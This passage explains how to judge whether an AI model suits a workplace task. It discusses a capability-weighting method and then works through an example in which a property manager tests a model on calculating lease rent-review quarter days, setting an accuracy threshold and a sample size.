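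For the other half of the comparison, 410 workers in six kinds of job chose the five activities that mattered most in their work. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. The method then averages a system's levels on those capabilities, weighted by these points.

Suppose one activity depends 70% on semantic memory and 30% on action planning, and another has the opposite weights. The systems' average levels were 5.59 and 1.99, so the scores are

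first activity: 0.7 × 5.59 + 0.3 × 1.99 = 4.51

second activity: 0.3 × 5.59 + 0.7 × 1.99 = 3.07

The first activity is therefore the better one to try. (These scores are logarithms of those Prunty and colleagues use, so they rank the activities in the same order.) Neither score is a probability of success. A system can also fail a high-scoring activity because it lacks one necessary ability. If it can't plan the first activity, it will fail however many facts it knows.

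Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose true levels they had chosen. It picked the more suitable of two systems for an activity 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the simulated systems fit the same assumptions that the method uses, so this shows only that it can recover levels if those assumptions hold. It is not yet known whether the method picks the right tasks in a real office. The researchers recommend using it to choose what to try out, not as a substitute for trying it.

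This method relies on human psychology in two ways. The researchers set the levels by imagining what share of people could meet each demand, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5. Workers decide which capabilities an activity needs. The researchers first explained every capability to them with examples, but each worker could give points to only five. Workers may well leave out abilities that all their colleagues have, such as remembering that a file still exists after someone closes it. Those are the abilities an employer most needs to check in a model.

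### Whether to hand over an unusual clerical task

None of these methods would establish whether a model will succeed at a small office's one unusual job, but their principles help. For example, a property manager might have 600 business leases whose rent changes on the first quarter day after the fifth anniversary of signing. For each lease, a clerk has to find the date of signing, add five years and pick the next quarter day, which takes about two minutes. The quarter days are 25 March, 24 June, 29 September and 25 December for the 540 English leases, and the 28th of February, May, August and November for the 60 Scottish ones.

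The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a failure rate of about 5% on two-minute tasks. This is only a reason to test the model before trusting it, because the curve comes from software tasks and an older model. Knowing that the model can draft a good lease doesn't predict its success on a two-minute task any better.

The English dates are probably much more common in text than the Scottish ones, so task probability gives a reason to test the two separately. A clerk who could do one set could do the other as soon as she had the list of dates. The manager therefore puts the right list in every prompt and tries 20 leases of each kind, with answers her clerk has already worked out. She includes some awkward cases, such as a lease signed on a quarter day. She also runs each lease five times, each in a new conversation. Suppose these are the results:

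| | English leases | Scottish leases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Leases right all five times, out of 20 | 20 | 16 |

The model got the other four Scottish leases right only twice each, and its wrong answers were mostly English quarter days. The repeated attempts show that the errors are concentrated in particular leases, which she can read to find out what they have in common. With only one attempt at each lease, the errors might have looked like a few random slips.

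Next, she works out how accurate the model must be. A correct answer saves £2 of the clerk's time, and she estimates that a wrong one costs £80 in corrections and apologies. One mistake therefore cancels the savings from 40 correct answers, so the model is worth using only if it is right more than 40/41 of the time, or 97.6%. At 88% accuracy, she would lose nearly £8 per Scottish lease on average, so she leaves those to the clerk.

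The English result is perfect, but it covers only 20 different leases. If the model failed on 14% of English leases, she would still have about a 5% chance of picking 20 that it gets right. Repeating the same 20 doesn't reduce that chance. To be equally sure that the failure rate is below 2.4%, she needs 122 leases without a mistake, so she has the clerk check another 102. If the model gets them all right, she can give it the remaining 418 and keep checking a few each week.

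If it gets one wrong, she could have the model copy only the date of signing from each lease and use a spreadsheet formula to work out the quarter day. That would remove the step where familiar dates seem to mislead the model, and would make the Scottish leases worth trying again. She would still have to test the copying, since the formula wouldn't correct a date the model misread.

She should keep the test leases and their answers private. When the supplier replaces the model, she should test the new one on them before relying on it, even if the supplier announces higher scores on every benchmark. Her 122 correct leases are evidence about the old model, and the new one may handle the Scottish dates perfectly but misread handwritten dates that the old one got right. She should also add some new leases to the test, in case she has fitted her instructions too closely to the original leases.
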